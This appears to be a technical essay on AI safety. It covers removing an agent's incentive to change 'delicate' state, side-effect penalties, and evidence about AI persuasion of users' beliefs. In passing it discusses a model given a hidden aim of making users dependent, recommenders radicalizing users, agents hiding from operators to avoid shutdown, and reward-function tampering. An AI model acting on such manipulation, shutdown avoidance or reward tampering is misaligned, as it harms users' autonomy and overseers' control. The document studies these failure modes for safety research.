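A designer must measure a belief to treat it as delicate state. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) studied belief change in 1,035 people who each discussed an everyday question with the language model GPT-4o. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For example, those who said they felt lonely rated the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on it.

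Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting rises and falls alike. Every group had a conversation with the model, so the study can't show how much ratings would have moved if people had answered twice without one. Shen and colleagues took the second rating right after the conversation and did not follow up with participants, so some of the changes may not have lasted.

They then tested whether methods for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. Of nine measures taken from earlier work, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.137). How manipulative a reply looks may be a poor guide to how much it changes a belief. A designer who penalized manipulative wording instead of removing the incentive would therefore miss much of the belief change.

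Language models did better when asked to predict the change directly. Four models received the transcript, the statement and the participant's first rating, and their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes. Adding each participant's personality and background made little difference. But the predictions had a root-mean-square error of 20 to 22 points, at best slightly better than predicting the average change for everyone, which would have given an error of about 22 points (the standard deviation of the actual changes).

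How much this matters depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the belief's present value, a designer must measure the belief, which may take only a simple question, and know how the belief affects the reward. If the baseline is how the belief would change under some trusted policy, someone has to predict its course in a conversation that never happens. The models in this study had difficulty predicting belief changes even when given the full transcript of a real conversation. The participants' second ratings can't replace that prediction, because they depend on what the model said.

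A rating also covers only one statement, so the problem of proxies from the mobile game example remains. The model may still gain by changing a related belief that nobody recorded, such as the user's trust in the company that runs the service.

Some conversations are also meant to change beliefs. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. If a designer treated such beliefs as delicate, a model rewarded for correcting them would gain nothing by making a good argument. One of the two deception games described earlier had the same limitation.

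## Other factored models for avoiding side effects

Most research on side effects tries to keep an agent from changing part of its environment by forbidding or penalizing changes, rather than by removing the agent's reasons for making them. In this research, "side effect" means any change outside the assigned task, including by-products, such as dirt on a carpet, and changes that help the agent, such as moving a box out of its way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the box but not on the carpet, so a method that only removes incentives would not keep the carpet clean.

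### Free, locked and unknown features

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) classifies the features of a factored MDP by whether the agent may change them. The agent may change *free* features and must never change *locked* ones. Features it has not been told about are *unknown*, and the agent treats them as locked until it has asked.

In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet. Two other routes require it to move a box, which might contain something fragile, and open a door. A fourth goes around the boxes but still requires opening the door.

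The robot finds its best permitted plan with a linear program. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program maximizes $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, subject to the environment's transition probabilities and one safety constraint:

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{whenever a locked or unknown feature differs in } s \text{ from its initial value.}$$

This constraint applies no matter who made the change. If a cleaner opens a locked door, every state with the door open violates it, so the robot must either stop the cleaner or have no permitted plan. This problem doesn't arise in Zhang and colleagues' examples because only the robot acts in them.

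Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the user. An algorithm called DomPolicies therefore finds the ones that could matter:

1. Treat all unknown features as free, find the best plan, and list the unknown features that it changes.
2. Lock some of the listed features, find the best plan again, and add any new features that it changes.
3. Continue until the list stops growing and every combination of listed features has an optimal plan. Skip a combination if an earlier plan is already known to be the best for it.

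Here are the robot's routes with invented lengths, plus a long detour that changes nothing:

| Unknown features the route changes | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| carpet | 6 |
| box 1 and door | 8 |
| box 2 and door | 9 |
| door | 12 |
| none | 20 |

When nothing is locked, the robot crosses the carpet. If the carpet is locked, it moves box 1. If box 1 is locked too, it moves box 2, and if all three are locked, it uses only the door. If the carpet and the door are locked, it takes the detour. These five calculations are enough to cover all 16 combinations of the four features. The room also contains a third box and another door, but no optimal plan changes them, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

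A second algorithm, MMRQ-k, chooses $k$ features to ask about in a single query. For each possible query, it looks for the case in which the robot would lose most by not having asked a different query of the same size. This loss is the query's maximum regret, and the algorithm picks the query for which it is smallest. With $k = 2$, for example:

| Features in the query | Worst case | Maximum regret, in steps |
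| --- | --- | --- |
| carpet and door | the user allows changes to box 1 and the door only | $12 - 8 = 4$ |
| carpet and box 1 | the user allows changes to box 1 and the door only | $20 - 8 = 12$ |
| box 1 and door | the user allows changes to the carpet only | $20 - 6 = 14$ |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. Permission to move box 1 is useless to it without permission to open the door.

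Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. The algorithm found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A greedy method did nearly as well for very small queries, but did worse when there were many more relevant features than the robot could ask about.

This version assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, drops that assumption. The robot asks about as few features as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

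Both papers calculate when a question is worth asking, but agents that learn from examples may not learn when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training small tool-using agents on actions they must not take. On new tasks with an ambiguous contact, none of the trained versions had learned to ask which contact the user meant.

### Learning which side effects matter

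Zhang and colleagues' robot knows that it will dirty the carpet by crossing it, and is unsure only whether anyone minds. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) considers an agent whose model omits whatever its task doesn't need. In its example, a robot pushes a box to a goal as fast as it can, and the robot's model doesn't include the fact that this will dirty a rug on the way. The method covers only side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and that don't prevent the agent from finishing its task.

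The agent first collects feedback about its actions. It then fits a model that predicts a penalty for each state and action, and makes a new plan using both the task reward and the learned penalty. Because the task has priority, the agent may reduce side effects only as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of task reward, the slack $\delta$.

Solving the task twice, once normally and once with every harmful action disabled, shows how much slack complete avoidance would need. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the way round the rug takes 13, the required slack is 3 (ignoring discounting). If the rug covers the whole floor, no finite slack is enough and the user has to choose a limit. Slack therefore allows a compromise that locking rules out, which is useful because a user may prefer some dirt on the rug to a robot that takes ten times as long.

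While planning, the agent enforces the limit step by step. With $Q_1(s,a)$ for the best task return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the actions it may consider are

$$\{a : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \leq (1-\gamma)\,\delta\} .$$

These small losses can never add up to more than $\delta$, but the rule also limits the loss at each step. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a slack of 3, the agent may give up only 0.15 at any one step. If the two routes split at a single junction, choosing the detour there gives up about 3 at once. If the rule is taken literally, the robot would have to cross the rug even though the detour is within the slack.

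Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on five 15×15 box-pushing maps, with a penalty of 10 for severe side effects and 5 for mild ones. Corrections, where a person stops the robot and gives it an acceptable action, needed few samples. Random questions about single actions reduced side effects substantially after about 500 answers. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contain no information about places the demonstrator never went. Avoiding side effects completely, where possible, typically raised the expected cost of the task by no more than 15%.

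Learning worked much less well when the researchers removed the type of surface from the robot's state. A robot that can't distinguish rug from bare floor can't learn to avoid rugs. Similarly, the designer of a delicate MDP can't put a variable in the delicate state if the model doesn't include it.

When the robot can't avoid a side effect, a person may be able to change the environment, for example by moving the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses such changes by weighing how much each one reduces the penalty against its cost.

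### Sharing the blame among several robots

One robot carrying a large shelf may leave enough room in a corridor for people to pass, while three together block it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study harm of this kind, which no robot causes alone. They sort features by who can change them:

- local features, such as a robot's position, belong to one robot;
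- static global features, such as ocean currents, affect every robot but none can change them;
- dynamic global features, such as the sizes and locations of the shelves that robots are moving, describe the shared environment, and robots can change them.

The penalty for side effects depends only on the dynamic global features. Each robot first plans its own task, and a central monitor calculates the penalty $R_N(s)$ that the robots incur together. If this is above a set tolerance, an algorithm called RECON divides it among them. For robot $i$, it considers reachable states that differ from the present one only in dynamic global features that the robot controls, and finds the lowest penalty among them, $m_i(s)$. The robot's share of the blame is

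$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s), \qquad b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - m_i(s)\big),$$

where $R_N^*$ is the largest possible joint penalty and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each robot then plans again, with its share as a penalty of lower priority than its task.

Suppose two robots block a corridor and incur the maximum penalty of 10. If the first carried a small shelf, the penalty would fall to 4, but nothing the second could carry would lower it. Then $b_1 = 8$ and $b_2 = 5$, so their shares are about 6.2 and 3.8. The formula assigns less blame to a robot that can't reduce the penalty, but the second robot still gets more than a third of the total.

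Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method on two TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, making deliveries on an indoor course. The robots received a joint penalty whenever one or both entered a marked area, and the layout made it impossible to avoid these areas completely. They compared a version of RECON that also predicts penalties for new situations with three alternatives:

| Method | Side-effect states encountered |
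| --- | --- |
| each robot plans only for its task | 40.3% |
| difference reward, another way of dividing the penalty | 38.9% |
| considerate reward, which adds a weighted concern for others | 46.8% |
| RECON with predicted penalties | 10.3% |

The standard deviations were between about 5 and 7 percentage points, so RECON's advantage is clear on this course, though the test used only two robots and the method is meant for large groups. The considerate robots did worst because, with so few of them, the joint penalty was low and each became less cautious. In all these comparisons, the monitor started with a penalty function. When designers have no acceptable penalty, as with a delicate state, the monitor has no penalty to divide among the robots.

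### Penalties on change that need no marked features

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, avoid having to list features or rate side effects. They reward an agent for leaving the environment in a condition where it could still do other tasks. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can no longer put flowers in it. Each possible future task $i$ is to reach some goal state. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there from state $s$, the extra reward is

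$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big] .$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks, and $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise.

This reward can make an agent prevent changes that people make. In one test environment, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can't complete any future task involving the sushi, so it gains by taking the dish off the belt. If one such task would take three steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, saving the dish raises that task's value from 0 to $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*. It exists if some policy earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, when the reward for the current task is set to zero.

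They remove it by imagining a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. A future task now pays only once both agents have reached the goal, which in a deterministic environment gives it a value of

$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))},$$

where $s'$ is the second agent's state. The second agent has let the customer eat the sushi and can never reach the goal, so the task is worth 0 whatever the first agent does. In the experiment, the agent took the dish every time without the baseline and never with it. A neural network that estimated the rewards was less reliable, but the baseline still reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode.

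The proof that this works covers only deterministic environments. In a stochastic environment, a person might enter the room one time in ten and knock over a vase. The agent should not stop the person, but it also should not break the vase the other nine times. The baseline must therefore have the same random events as the real episode, which is hard to arrange outside a simulator. The path-specific objective has the same problem.

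*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \ldots, R_n$. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn from $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, its reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

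For example, suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and pushing a box into a corner reduces one to 4. The penalty is then $(6/20)\lambda = 0.3\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The auxiliary rewards need not involve boxes. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, five random ones were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses a single learned auxiliary reward to extend the method to SafeLife, a larger game in which the effects of an action can spread unpredictably.

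AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent about to be shut down could hide from its operators without penalty, since hiding leaves it more able than being switched off. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) also compares each action with doing nothing, but its penalty is meant to cover only negative effects, so it would need some other safeguard against an agent avoiding shutdown.

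Doing nothing never incurs an AUP penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to interfere with the sushi. However, this step-by-step comparison can fail to prevent delayed harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go to the shop. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. Even if the method predicts this and penalizes opening the door, closing it afterwards doesn't remove that penalty. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

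A baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode gives the robot a reason to close the door, but it can also make it undo its own work. If the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from disposal, it might collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have been gone by default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the robot for every state in which the vase is intact, so that throwing it away loses reward.

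Two recent papers compute the penalty from different quantities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with scores from any set of overseers. It also adjusts $\lambda$ during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the rate at which an action does harm compared with a reference action, which can come from a baseline policy.

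*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measures how much penalizing side effects reduces agents' helpfulness. Language-model agents could do favours for one another, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. Among favours set up as traps, penalizing that harm reduced its rate from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions seemed to help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways.

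### A box and a wooden floor

Suppose a robot has to get past a box to reach its charger, and it gets a reward of −1 for each step. Pushing the box aside takes 5 steps in total but scratches the floor half the time. Lifting the box takes 8 steps and never scratches the floor. Going around the box takes 12 steps and changes nothing. The owner doesn't mind where the box goes but wants the floor kept smooth. For now, scratches don't affect how the robot drives.

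If the box is free and the floor is locked, the robot lifts the box, because any chance of scratching the floor violates the constraint. If the box's status is unknown, the robot goes around it until it has asked.

With a penalty $w$ for each scratch, pushing has an average total penalty of $5 + w/2$, so the robot lifts the box only if $w$ is more than 6. If the task has priority and the slack is only 2 steps, lifting is too slow and the robot pushes, however bad the scratches are. A general penalty on change may also apply to moving the box. If that penalty is more than 4, the robot goes all the way round to avoid moving a box that nobody cares about.

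To remove the incentive instead, the designer treats the floor as delicate and the box as robust. The path-specific objective scores each action as if the floor stayed smooth, which gives $-5$ for pushing the box and $-8$ for lifting it. The robot therefore pushes the box, which accidentally scratches the floor half the time, like the robot that smashed the vase in the corridor.

Now suppose scratches improve the grip of the robot's wheels. One day, with no box in the way, the robot could use 2 steps to roughen the floor and save 1 step on each of the next ten trips, a net gain of 8. A lock still prevents this. A penalty of 7, which was enough to make the robot lift the box, no longer is, because the robot still comes out 1 ahead. The path-specific objective doesn't require anyone to decide what a smooth floor is worth. It evaluates all ten trips as if the floor were still smooth, so roughening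 it scores $-2$ and the robot has no reason to do it.

| Method | What it forbids or discourages | What it permits | What it needs in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locking | any chance of a scratch | moving the box, if it is free | a list of free and locked features, or someone to ask, and a model of what each action changes |
| Learned penalty with slack | scratches that the robot can avoid within the slack | scratches that would cost more than the slack to avoid | feedback about scratches, the slack, and a state that includes whatever predicts them |
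| Penalty on change | changes that affect what the robot could do later, including moving the box | any change that is worth its penalty | a baseline, a weight, and a set of future tasks or auxiliary rewards |
| Incentive removal | scratching the floor to benefit from the scratches | scratching it as a by-product, and moving the box | which variables are delicate, their assumed course, and how they affect the reward |

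Locking a feature, or penalizing changes to it, works better for a floor than for people's tastes. A recommender can hardly avoid changing tastes, and designers have good reason not to rank them. A designer can also combine methods in one agent, for example by penalizing a household robot for scratching the floor while treating its owner's opinions as delicate.

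## Whether removing the incentive makes an agent safe

A designer who trains an agent on a path-specific objective (PSO) hopes that it will do the delicate state little harm. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Everything delicate is in $Z$.
2. The trained agent has no incentive to control $Z$.
3. $Z$ is stable, so actions with some other aim are unlikely to harm it.

If all three are true, the agent's effect on $Z$ is unlikely to be bad. But a badly chosen reward can still do damage in the robust state, as when a recommender drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

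A claim that harm is "unlikely" also needs to specify a length of time. If an assistant has a one in a thousand chance of harming a user's beliefs on any given day, the chance that it does so at least once over a year of daily use is $1 - 0.999^{365}$, or about 31%.

### Errors in the diagram

Designers who agree that political beliefs are delicate can still pick the wrong variable to represent them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of the algorithmic feed on the social media platform X changed some users' opinions on current issues but had no detectable effect on their partisanship. A designer who put only partisanship in $Z$ would have left out the opinions that changed.

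A poorly estimated baseline need not bring the incentive back, but a bad measurement of the delicate state can.

Suppose the site that shows five posts about cats or pandas surveys users' opinions, but the survey misses half of those who become fond of pandas. The site also records each user's clicks, which the designer treats as robust state. The data then include many users whom the survey lists as indifferent but who have already clicked on a panda post, and all of them click on the next panda post too.

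The designer now freezes the survey answer at "indifferent" and calculates scores from these data. The first panda post gets a click from 40% of users, who then click on the other four, so five panda posts score 2.0. Five cat posts score 0.97. The agent has no incentive to change survey answers, but its incentive to change opinions is as strong as before. The theorem is true of the variable that the designer labelled $Z$, but the diagram did not include the opinion itself.

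### Whether a trained agent behaves like an optimal one

The proof that a PSO removes the incentive applies to optimal policies in the modified environment, and training only approximates these policies. A PSO also doesn't penalize changing the delicate state but only removes the benefit, so an agent that has already learned to change it may continue to do so.

Suppose a company retrains an agent that has already learned to show pandas, and that 49% of new users click on a first panda post, instead of 40%. The five panda posts actually earn $0.49 \times 5 = 2.45$ clicks. With opinions frozen, they score about 0.93, against 0.97 for five cat posts. If retraining stops before the agent has learned this difference of 0.035 clicks, the agent will keep changing users' opinions. At 40%, the difference was 0.31, which is much easier to learn from.

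Armstrong and Gorman expect a similar problem when an agent estimates its score with a learned model. In the data, manipulative actions are correlated with high spending. Replacing one variable in the calculation may weaken that correlation, but they see no general reason for it to disappear. If it remains, the agent would still lean towards the actions that were best under the original objective.

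The rest of the training process matters too. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that selecting among recommenders can bring back an incentive that each recommender's own training leaves hidden. A company could bring back the incentive in the same way if it trained several versions on a PSO and then released whichever got the most real clicks.

A designer with a simulator can test for this by offering the trained agent pairs of actions with equal path-specific scores, where one action in each pair also changes $Z$ in a way that would increase ordinary reward later. If the agent consistently prefers that action, it has learned to use the delicate state, even if the diagram implies otherwise.

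### Why stability is hard to prove

Farquhar and colleagues concede that stability "seems hard to prove", although a single example can show that a system is unstable. They describe proving stability as contingent, empirical and a matter of degree, because no manipulable state is safe from every possible behaviour.

Testing gives only an upper limit on the risk. If 3,000 people use a system and none comes to harm, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. A service with ten million users could stay within that limit and harm 10,000 of them. The limit also applies only to the behaviour the company tested, so a retrained agent needs a new test.

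*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomly assigning people to a type of conversation reveals the effect of the assignment. Without further assumptions, it does not reveal the effect of what was said, because participants shape their own conversations. A therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same uncivil chatbot may have quite different exchanges with it. The effect of assignment is enough for a company that wants to know what its present system does to its present users, but predicting what the next version will do requires knowing which content caused the change.

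Stability is also hard to reconcile with subtlety. A state is stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, but some states are delicate because nobody can defend a ranking of their values. Someone who refuses to rank political views can't call a shift to the left or right harmful. They could treat every change as harmful, but then hardly anything to do with people would be stable. It seems more sensible to count only outcomes that nearly everyone deplores, such as support for violence. But designers who can name those outcomes could also write a penalty for them, and to that extent the state isn't subtle.

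### Harm that comes with the reward

Farquhar and colleagues present their radicalization example as a case of an unstable system. In that example, the content that most interests a user also does the damage.

Suppose a site has equal numbers of two kinds of article. Extreme articles get a click 60% of the time and radicalize everyone who sees them. Moderate articles get a click 40% of the time and don't affect anyone's opinions. The site serves each user once, so opinions have no effect on its clicks. A recommender that picks at random radicalizes half its users. One that maximizes clicks shows only extreme articles and radicalizes them all. Training it on a PSO makes no difference, because extreme articles still score 0.6 and moderate ones 0.4.

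The harm in this example grows with the agent's skill at getting clicks. A recommender that picks out the more interesting kind of article 70% of the time radicalizes 70% of its users, and a perfect one radicalizes everyone, even though neither has any reason to persist with a user who resists.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest modelling such cases through the *mutual information* between the delicate state and the utility, an idea they take from Armstrong and Gorman. This measures how much knowing one variable tells you about the other:

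$$I(Z;U) = \sum_{z,u} p(z,u)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z,u)}{p(z)\,p(u)} .$$

With articles chosen at random, let $Z$ be whether the user is radicalized and $U$ whether they click. The four combinations have probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the mutual information between $Z$ and $U$ is about 0.03 bits, compared with 1 bit for complete dependence. Even this small dependence is enough for an optimal recommender to radicalize everyone. If the *moderate* articles were the more interesting ones, the mutual information would be the same, but the recommender would radicalize nobody.

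The measure can also fail after release. Once the recommender shows only extreme articles, every user is radicalized, so $Z$ no longer varies and the mutual information is zero. A designer has to calculate the mutual information while recommendations still vary.

How safe the agent is depends heavily on which posts it can recommend. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, the agent will change them whichever one it recommends. Changing the agent's objective can't prevent this, though changing the available posts might.

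### Are political beliefs stable?

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues suggested that stability might be a reasonable assumption for systems that "already withstand competitive pressures", with political preferences as their example. This is an odd argument for stability, because parties and campaigners apply those pressures on purpose. A belief that withstands them is hard to manipulate, and a belief that nobody could manipulate wouldn't be delicate. The argument works better if the pressures roughly cancel out.

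Much of the recent evidence concerns systems instructed to persuade, which tests manipulability. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader. Across the first two studies, the AI systems moved agreement by 13.9 points out of 100 compared with a non-political chat, while elite debaters moved it by 8.3. No individual human did better than the AI average after the researchers allowed for chance.

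When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Political opinions can evidently be manipulated in the short run. The fading is somewhat reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about an assistant that people consult every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

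One of their findings may also be relevant to stability. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, for both humans and AI. Limiting the AI to human speed and length removed its advantage over coached debaters. An assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone may still make many claims, because people asked it for information. But the persuaders chose claims that favoured one side, and a more mixed selection might have much less effect.

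For stability, the most direct recent evidence comes from Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read one of four kinds of summary of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. One kind came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the others, either with instructions simply to act as a historian and teacher or with a deliberate political framing. All were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

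| Summary | Average opinion |
| --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

The system had no instruction to persuade in the second row, yet its summaries left opinions 0.1 points more liberal than Wikipedia did, about half the effect of deliberately liberal framing. The standardized difference is 0.14, which is small. The result is also fragile, because when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary summaries had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect. The comparison is between two texts, so it can't show that Wikipedia is neutral. Still, accurate answers from a system with no instruction to persuade may all lean the same way, in which case their influences would not cancel out.

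Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment on X. In 2023 they paid active American users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of political attitudes. Users who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. One of the researchers told PsyPost (2026) that such effects are small by convention, but that they appeared within seven weeks and people use these feeds for years.

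If X's algorithm optimizes only for engagement, this is a mild real-world case of interesting content that also changes minds. The posts it selected had several times as many likes and were more often conservative. But Gauthier and colleagues say such effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, and their experiment can't show whether anyone intended the shift. If someone did, the result is evidence that people's views can be manipulated.

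A smaller study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), reports that 31% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot and 59% after talking to one that always disagreed. All 83 participants, across three groups, talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how many of the 31% would have changed their minds without one.

The evidence supports the conjecture fairly well for party loyalty, at least over seven weeks, but the conjecture looks doubtful for opinions on current issues. The measured shifts are small, but the experiments are short, and a designer who assumed stability would be relying on small effects not to build up over years of use. Nobody trained a system on a PSO in these experiments, so they test whether beliefs are stable, not whether the method works.

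### Adding a monitor or a penalty

A company that removes the incentive could also monitor the delicate state for side effects by regularly surveying people who use the system and a comparison group who don't. To detect a shift of 0.12 standard deviations with 80% power, it would need about 1,100 people in each group, or about 110,000 in each for a shift a tenth that size.

Monitoring requires somebody to decide which changes are alarming, which is close to the ranking that designers wanted to avoid. The company also learns of harm only after it has happened, and withdrawing the system may not undo it. In the X experiment, turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Users who had earlier switched it on had followed conservative activists, and people tend to keep following such accounts afterwards. If the company uses the survey results to train the agent, $Z$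 becomes part of the reward again, and the agent has an incentive to influence people's opinions or their answers.

Adding a penalty for changing $Z$ acts earlier, and it works better in combination with a PSO than by itself. Suppose new users click on a first panda post with probability 0.55, so that pandas are both more interesting than cats and more likely to change opinions. An agent trained on a PSO then shows pandas, and 55% of users become fond of them. The designer could subtract a penalty for each changed opinion:

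| Score before the penalty | Five cats | Five pandas | Penalty needed for the agent to show only cats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| actual clicks | 0.97 | 2.75 | more than 3.24 clicks |
| clicks with opinions frozen | 0.97 | 1.16 | more than 0.35 clicks |

The PSO already removes the gain from later clicks by users who now like pandas, so the penalty only has to outweigh what remains and can be about a tenth as large. A designer who sets the penalty slightly wrong is also less likely to leave the agent with a reason to change users' opinions.

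The designer now has to decide how much to penalize a changed opinion. The penalty also creates a new path from the action through $Z$ to the agent's score, so the proof that the agent has no incentive to control $Z$ no longer applies. Like other penalties on change, it can also give the agent a reason to prevent changes with other causes, such as a popular film about pandas, unless the designer can predict those changes and allow for them. Even then, the penalty would count it as damage when a good argument changed someone's mind.

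The damage is also hard to measure. An experiment can show how far a post moves the average opinion, but a post that moves half its readers one way and half the other can leave the average unchanged.

### Protecting only what can be isolated

A more cautious designer could use the method only for systems that can be isolated, which include a stored reward function but not people's opinions. If the reward function takes up a kilobyte of a one-terabyte disk, a write to a random location has about a one in a billion chance of hitting it.

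Even here, the agent's actions aren't random. A program rewarded for freeing disk space might delete the folder that contains its reward function along with a thousand others. It wouldn't be trying to tamper with its reward, but the actions that earn the reward would still cause the harm, as with the extreme articles. The designer has to check that the task gives the agent no reason to act on the delicate part, or keep that part where the agent can't affect it while doing the task.

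If isolation were perfect, no arrow would run from the agent's actions to $Z$, and removing the incentive would be unnecessary. Removing it is useful when isolation is good but incomplete, because accidents are then rare and an agent with nothing to gain from the reward function has no reason to search for a way to affect $Z$.

Armstrong and Gorman mention an extreme version from Armstrong's earlier work on value indifference. The agent plans as if a random future event will turn out a particular way, and nothing it does now can affect that event. The event then shares no information with anything the agent can influence, so a learned model can't use another variable as a proxy for it.

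Restricting the method like this excludes recommender systems, the main application Farquhar and colleagues developed it for. A designer can prevent an agent from changing its reward function, but a recommender can't make interesting suggestions without being able to influence the user's tastes.
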